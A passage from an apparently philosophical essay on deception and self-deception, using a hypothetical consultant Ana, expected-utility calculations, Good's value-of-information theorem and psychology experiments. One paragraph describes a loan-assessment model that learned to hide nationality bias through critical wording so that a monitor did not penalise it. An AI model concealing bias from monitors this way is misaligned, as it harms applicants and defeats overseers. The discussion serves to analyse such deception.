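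Ana's reports about herself can go wrong in a similar way. On the revisionist account, when Ben asks what she thinks, her answer comes from her self-model, not from the state that makes her keep the weekend free. Even if Clara learned to predict those answers perfectly from Ana's brain, she would have learned only what Ana thinks she believes.

### History and targets

Functional deception depends on history, so Clara could not learn whether Ana's habit of naming early dates deceives Ben even from a complete picture of Ana's brain on Monday. Lewis's P includes Ana's past, so Clara can see from it that for years work has followed whenever Ana named an early date.

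But even Ana's complete history is not enough. Suppose two women are physically identical and have had the same experiences, including every word their clients said to them. One woman's clients believed her dates and hired her for that reason. The other woman's clients silently added two weeks to every date and hired her because they liked her confidence. Only the first woman's habit has the function of misleading, and the two cases differ only in what the clients were thinking. This is consistent with Lewis's assumption that physically identical people have the same attitudes, because the women do share all their attitudes, and whether a habit deceives is not an attitude.

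Intentional deception also depends on facts outside the deceiver, such as whether the report is late. They can even affect how we describe a belief. Lewis discusses Pierre, who has heard of a pretty city called Londres. We say Pierre believes London is pretty. If the city he had heard called Londres had been Bristol, we would say he believed Bristol was pretty, though nothing in his head would be different.

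Thormann makes history necessary for deliberate deception too. He defines simplified versions of belief and desire by their function, which is to jointly produce behaviour that would bring about what the agent desires if what it believes is true. The same belief must also be able to combine with different desires to produce different behaviour. Even a thermostat meets this standard for temperatures. On his definition, an agent deceives strategically only if its behaviour results from a simplified desire that the target believe something false and a simplified belief that the behaviour will achieve this. He thinks these functions come from design, training or selection, so an exact copy of lying Ana that formed by chance would have none of the states he requires. Lewis need not agree, since for him a state's usual causes and effects can make it a belief.

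A model trained to assess loan applications illustrates what each kind of fact contributes. Smith and colleagues describe how the model summarises an application and another copy of it makes the decision from the summary. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality openly. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. Only the model's inner states could show whether it plans this concealment or has merely acquired a reflex. The training record explains why the critical language persisted, since it affected the decision without attracting a penalty. An observer also has to know how the monitor works to say that the language persisted by misleading it. The summaries can mislead a monitor that judges whether they are fair, but not one that only searches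 for the names of countries, because it makes no judgement about bias.

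## What deception and self-deception cost the agent

Clara also wanted to know how the late report harms Ana, and she cannot tell from the result alone. Suppose lying Ana loses a client when the report fails to arrive. If the client would have left on Monday anyway on hearing the truth, the lie cost her nothing. A cost is therefore a difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise:

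cost = U(alternative) − U(what happened)

U gives each outcome a value according to some set of desires, and the alternative is a specified way Ana could have been or acted instead. A negative cost means she gained. Where chance is involved, Clara compares probability-weighted averages of U. She has to choose both the alternative and the desires, and changing either can turn a gain into a loss.

### A job that depends on the data

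A client offers self-deceived Ana a new job that relies on the same colleague's data. The job pays 100 if she finishes on time and costs her 50 if she doesn't, and declining pays 0. Ana thinks her probability of finishing on time is 0.9. Anyone who had read both of the colleague's messages carefully would say 0.2, which we assume is right.

- By her own estimate, the job is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85.
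- By the true probability, it is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20.

Based on the payments alone, the job is worth taking only if the probability is above one third, so her estimate leads her to accept a job that loses money on average. The difference between the two figures, 105, measures how wrong she is rather than how much she loses, because she was never going to get 85 on average, whatever she believed.

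Her confidence also benefits her. While she expects to finish, she sleeps well, which is worth 15 to her. The client can see that she is sincere and pays an extra 30 in advance, which she keeps whether or not she finishes. The total is −20 + 15 + 30 = 25. If Ana had been honest with herself and put her chances at 0.2, she would have declined and got 0, so on these figures she gains 25 by deceiving herself.

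Although the average is 25, she fails four times out of five and ends up with −5, slightly worse than if she had declined. The average is positive because she has 145 if she finishes. These figures cover only one job. If each failure also loses her later work worth more than about 31, the average gain disappears.

| Figure | Amount | What Clara has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own expectation | 85 | The probability that guides Ana's choice |
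| True expectation | −20 | The real chance that Ana finishes, including whether she will work on Thursdays, and how much success and failure matter to her |
| Comfort | 15 | How Ana feels, and how she would have felt with an accurate estimate |
| Better fee | 30 | What the client would have paid if Ana had sounded doubtful |
| Alternative | 0 | What Ana would have done with an accurate estimate |

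Ana's expectation is not part of the total, but it explains why she accepted. On the revisionist account of self-deception, she may put her chances at 0.2 and mistakenly believe that she is confident. In that case, she would probably find an excuse to decline if the client offered no extra fee, and she would have enjoyed feeling confident without losing anything.

### Choosing the alternative and the desires

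Clara could instead compare Ana with a fully informed Ana, who knows whether she will finish. The informed Ana would take the job only if she was going to finish, which happens one time in five. She would then get the 100, the comfort and the better fee, which total 145, so her average is 0.2 × 145 = 29. Self-deceived Ana averages 4 less.

If Clara wants to know how much self-deception harms Ana, the honest Ana is the fairer comparison, because the fully informed Ana also knows things she could not have learned just by being honest with herself. The fully informed Ana is more useful for working out how much ignorance harms her, whatever its source, and Clara could compare the mistaken Ana with her too.

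Even giving the honest Ana "the same evidence" requires deciding whether that includes the unopened message. If she weighed the first message fairly but left the second unopened, she might put her chances at 0.4 and take the job. She would then face the same −20 as the self-deceived Ana, so the self-deception would have affected only the comfort and the fee.

The choice of desires matters as much. Suppose the figures so far reflect what Ana believes she wants, a distinguished career, but she mostly wants free evenings. By her actual desires, losing those evenings to this job is worth −40, which turns her gain of 25 into a loss of 15. Her actual desires seem the better measure, provided that Clara can identify them, partly because they will largely determine whether Ana is glad or sorry afterwards. Someone could argue for using the desires Ana believes she has, since she would sincerely reject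 any other verdict, and an observer who overrules people about what they want can justify a great deal of interference. But that argument is about what Clara may do with her answer.

Habitual Ana keeps giving early dates because they win her work. Measured by income, the habit benefits her, but if she would rather have less work, it harms her each time it wins her a job.

### The value of free information

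Self-deceived Ana could have corrected her estimate by opening one message. A theorem in decision theory implies that an ordinary maximiser of expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before deciding than by deciding now. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note and Hosiasson in a 1931 article.

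Let A_j stand for the acts open to Ana and e_k for the possible contents of the message. The two expected utilities are:

- Deciding now: max_j Σ_k P(e_k) U(A_j | e_k)
- Reading first: Σ_k P(e_k) max_j U(A_j | e_k)

If the agent decides now, she must choose one act for all the messages she might have received. If she reads first, she can choose the best act for each message, and she can still choose the same act every time. Reading first is therefore at least as valuable as deciding now, and more valuable if some possible message would change her mind.

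A more cautious Ana thinks the message is equally likely to be good or bad. Her probability of finishing would be 0.8 after good news and 0.2 after bad, so it is 0.5 before she reads the message. If she takes the job without reading, she expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25. If she reads first, she takes the job after good news, when it is worth 70, and declines it after bad news. She then expects 0.5 × 70 = 35, so the message is worth 10 to her.

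The theorem uses the agent's own probabilities, so it also covers the Ana who is 90% sure of finishing. However confident she is, she should expect to lose nothing by opening the message. This holds even if she only skims it, because *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 2022) extends Good's result to evidence that leaves a person uncertain what she has learned. If she is still reluctant to open the message, either she is making a mistake or one of the theorem's assumptions is false of her.

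Some philosophers think those assumptions fail quite often. A post called *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion clearly false. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the sound advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only as a way to do this. According to the traditional reply, which Wheeler reports as "lore" in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, apparent exceptions always involve a hidden cost of learning. If so, the theorem is correct, but Clara has to find the hidden cost and include it. *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* sorts people's reasons for not wanting to know into loss of enjoyment, lack of self-control and what the information would reveal to others. All three could apply to Ana.

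### Comfort

The theorem assumes that Ana cares about what happens and not about what she believes. If she values feeling confident, opening the message can make her worse off even though it is free. Prelec's diagnostic utility is a value of this kind.

Caring about comfort gives her a reason not to read the message only if bad news would lower her comfort more than good news would raise it. Suppose her comfort is 30 times her probability of finishing. It is 15 now, and would be 24 after good news and 6 after bad. The average is still 15, so she expects to lose no comfort by reading. If her comfort would instead be 18 after good news and −10 after bad, the average falls to 4. Reading then has a total value of 35 + 4 = 39, compared with 25 + 15 = 40 for leaving the message closed.

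### A later self who would give up

Ignorance can also help someone who expects to make a choice later that she now thinks wrong. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, model a person who must decide whether to make an effort that costs c for a chance s of gaining V. She discounts the future by the usual factor δ, and gives everything later than the present moment an extra weight β, which is below 1. When the time comes, she makes the effort only if

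s > c / (βδV)

Beforehand, the cost and the gain are both in the future, so β affects them equally, and she wants her later self to make the effort whenever s > c / (δV).

Suppose that c is 30, V is 100, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. On Monday Ana wants to work on Thursday if her chance of success is above 0.3, but on Thursday she will work only if it is above 0.6. She thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9. If she stays ignorant, she will work on Thursday because the average chance, 0.65, is above 0.6. On Monday she values this at 0.65 × 100 − 30 = 35, leaving out β, which scales everything equally. If she finds out the chance, she will work only when it is 0.9, and the value falls to 0.5 × (90 − 30) = 30. Free and accurate information would therefore make her worse off by Monday's standards, although on Thursday she would prefer to have it.

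This Ana has not deceived herself, since 0.65 is the right estimate given what she knows. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) study the same kind of ignorance in someone who repeatedly decides whether to consume a good that may harm her later. They show that she may rationally stop learning how harmful it is, even when learning is free. In their model, every equilibrium with such ignorance is better for all her successive selves than the one in which she learns everything.

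Bénabou and Tirole extend the idea to self-deception by letting a person make herself less likely to remember bad news. If Ana's real chance is 0.4 but she has come to believe it is 0.7, she will work on Thursday, which is what she wanted on Monday. If her real chance is 0.2, the same belief makes her work for an average return of −10. If she also knows that her memory is selective, she will distrust even good news that she remembers correctly, because she may have forgotten something worse. Bénabou and Tirole therefore find that self-deception can lower a person's welfare and still persist. They add that confidence can also reduce effort. A student who expects to pass an exam easily may stop working for it, so people sometimes benefit from playing down their own ability.

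Ignorance can serve the present self instead. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* describes an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of participants chose to ignore free calorie information, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. They seem to have used ignorance as an excuse, to the detriment of their later selves. Clara must therefore decide whether to judge by Ana's desires on Monday or on Thursday before she can tell whether avoiding information left Ana worse off.

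### Being read by others

In the job example, the client pays an extra 30 because Ana is sincerely confident. If she had read the message with the bad news, she might have hesitated, and the client would have noticed. The proof of Good's theorem assumes that getting information doesn't change what each act would bring, but here reading the message changes what Ana would earn by accepting.

An experiment in *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2016) supports the assumption that confidence can help in this way. After a demanding mental task, half the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done better than other people. Their privately reported beliefs were 50% more overconfident than the control group's and responded less to objective feedback. Participants whose feedback happened to raise their confidence were also more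 persuasive face to face. This is good evidence for an effect of the kind Trivers predicted, but persuasion in a short meeting is little evidence of what happens later, when the client is still waiting for the report.

If Ana could read the bad news and still sound just as confident, she would not need to deceive herself to earn the extra fee. Her gain from self-deception therefore depends partly on how hard it would be for her to lie.

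### Forecasts after cheating

The amounts in Ana's example are invented, but Chance, Norton and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*, measured a real disadvantage of self-deception. According to National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves*, they gave a maths test to 76 students, half of whom could see the answers at the bottom of the page. The students then predicted their scores on a longer test, which they knew would have no answers. Those who had seen the answers to the first test predicted 81% on average and the others 72%, but neither group did better on the second test. Another 36 people, who only imagined taking the tests, expected the answers to raise their first score but did not foresee that this would also raise their forecast for the second.

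In a further version, participants could earn up to $20, depending on their second score and how accurately they had predicted it. Those who had seen the answers still overestimated their second scores and therefore earned less than the others. The control group is the honest alternative here, so the difference in earnings is a cost in the sense defined above, though it leaves out any pleasure the participants took in feeling clever. In a separate experiment, some students received a certificate for an above-average score on the first test. The certificate further raised the predictions of those who had seen the answers, but made no difference to the others.

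These participants may not all have deceived themselves. People who see an answer often feel they already knew it, and this could inflate a forecast without any wish to be clever. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, a follow-up by the same researchers, makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Among participants who had seen answers, those who scored higher on a self-deception questionnaire overestimated their next score by more (a correlation of 0.40), while a tendency to give others a good impression made no significant difference. In the follow-up's second experiment, with 148 people, seeing the answers again on a later test revived the inflated forecasts.

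Francesca Gino, who co-authored both papers, faces allegations of fabricating data in other work, which she denies. Data Colada, a blog that examines published research, says it found evidence of fraud in papers spanning more than a decade. Gino's three co-authors on the follow-up say on the website Many Co-Authors that she was not involved in collecting its data, but their statement does not cover the 2011 experiments. Results from other researchers therefore matter more than usual.

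Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, repeated the procedure with 47 students in China, who judged which half of a picture contained more dots. Students who had seen answers predicted they would get 33.8 out of 50 correct on the second test and got 19.9. The control group predicted 27.0 and got 20.7. This agrees with the original finding, but the control group also overestimated its score by more than 6 points, so seeing the answers explains at most about half of the first group's 14-point error. In a second experiment, the difference between the groups' predictions disappeared when participants received negative feedback after the first test.

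Paying people for accuracy does not always remove wishful forecasts. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) offered American football fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a game. Even for $50, fans of one of the teams were much more likely than neutral fans to predict that it would win. But in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2019) found that paying people for accurate beliefs reduced motivated reasoning. Good feedback had a lasting effect on what his participants believed about themselves, while the effect of bad feedback faded, apparently because they remembered it less well. If Ana is like them, one failed job may make her careful about the next offer but not about one a year later.

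### The effort of lying

An Ana who knows that her chance is 0.2 could take the job and pretend to be confident. If q is the probability that the client believes her and k is the cost of the effort, she can expect

−20 + 30q − k

She gets none of the comfort of self-deception. Even if lying took no effort, she would need to convince the client more than two thirds of the time to do better by lying than by declining. With k at 5, the threshold rises to five times in six.

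Psychologists usually measure the effort of lying by how much longer people take to give a false answer than a true one. According to *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects through a transfer paradigm*, the size of the difference varies, but no study has found that lies are faster. *Telling Lies* attributes the delay mainly to having to suppress the true answer and then choose among many possible false ones. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature of Lying in Offenders* found that offenders were substantially slower and made nearly twice as many errors when lying.

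It is less clear how much of this applies to Ana. The offenders lied when the experimenters told them to and had no listener to convince. Ana has to decide whether to lie and then convince someone, which could make lying harder for her. But she may also have had practice, and *Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) says that training can make lying easier, though other researchers dispute this. *Telling Lies* concludes that departing from one's normal way of communicating can take effort, and that choosing to tell the truth sometimes does too. If Ana has promised early dates for years, naming a realistic one might take her longer.

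Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, tried to compare lying and self-deception using ratings of mental effort from 83 students. The average rating was 62 in the group that could lie, 34 in the group they classed as self-deceiving and 29 in a control group. This fits the idea that people who believe what they say avoid the effort of lying. But the group that could lie also marked their own answers after the second test and worked out their scores, while the other two groups predicted their scores before taking it. Marking takes effort, so the higher rating may have had little to do with lying.
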